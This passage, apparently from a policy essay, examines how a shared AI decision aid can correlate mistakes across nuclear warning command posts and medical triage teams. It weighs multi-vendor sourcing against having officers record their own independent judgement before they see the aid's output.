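Average accuracy also doesn't show whether people make their mistakes at the same time. Suppose three command posts judge the same false alarm, and the military responds only if all three believe it. If officers at each post believe 10% of false alarms, independently of the other posts, all three will be wrong once in 1,000 false alarms. If they instead always follow the same aid, which is wrong about 5% of false alarms, each post will make half as many mistakes, but all three will be wrong once in 20 false alarms, 50 times as often.

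Real officers share training and procedures, so their mistakes are not independent either. But even if unaided posts would all be wrong together once in 100 false alarms, the shared aid would make such a joint error five times as likely. In June 1980, the command posts were seeing different attacks, which was one clue that the warning was false. An aid that gave every post the same wrong explanation could remove that clue. An adversary who fooled the aid could also fool every post at once.

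Shared errors matter less in triage, where medics mostly treat different patients. If one aid halves the mistakes of 20 medics, it halves the expected number of wrongly ranked patients, whether or not the medics make the same remaining mistakes. Those mistakes may all affect one kind of patient, such as people with hidden internal bleeding. But developers who find the fault in the aid can correct it for all 20 medics at once, which is harder with a habit the medics share.

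The June 2026 memorandum criticises dependence on single vendors and tells agencies to bring in models from several. This protects agencies if a company withdraws its model but protects them less against shared errors, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A stronger safeguard would be to have officers at one command post record their own judgement from the sensor data before they see the aid's. Their answers would be a more independent check during an alert and, over time, would show how well people do without the aid.
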